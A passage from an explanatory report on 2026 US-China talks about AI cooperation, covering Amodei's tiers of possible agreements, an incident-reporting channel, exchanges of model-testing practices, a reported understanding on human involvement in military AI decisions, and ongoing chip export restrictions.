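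An agreement with China could make it safer for American companies to slow down. Kumari reports that Amodei describes several levels of cooperation, the easiest of which is a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones include testing models for severe risks, a global standards body and limits on how fast AI improves itself. A broad agreement to slow all AI development would be hardest, because a country that cheated could gain so much. Amodei therefore wants agreements that each side can verify, or that are narrow enough for a country to survive the other's cheating.

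The two governments have started with the easier steps. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up the channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. There was already reason for caution, because Biden's officials held a first round of AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024 but never a second.

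Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and technical staff would have to run the channel. He thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. The United States has no general federal reporting rule for AI companies, although California has a state rule. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

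Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced more ambitious aims a week earlier. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he says he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could help both countries without slowing either, because better tests don't reveal how to build a stronger model. But some tests of hacking or weapons skills would be too sensitive to share.

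Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer version from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

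The understanding seems broader than one from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be very hard to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer thought about a strike or just approved what a machine recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

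Competition continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. In September, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society had described Beijing's difficulty in seeing what cooperation would look like if Washington wants help with safety while denying China the computing power to build frontier AI.

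Trump's own position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both he and Xi want regulations, but at the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the public accounts of their talks, neither leader promised to build AI more slowly.
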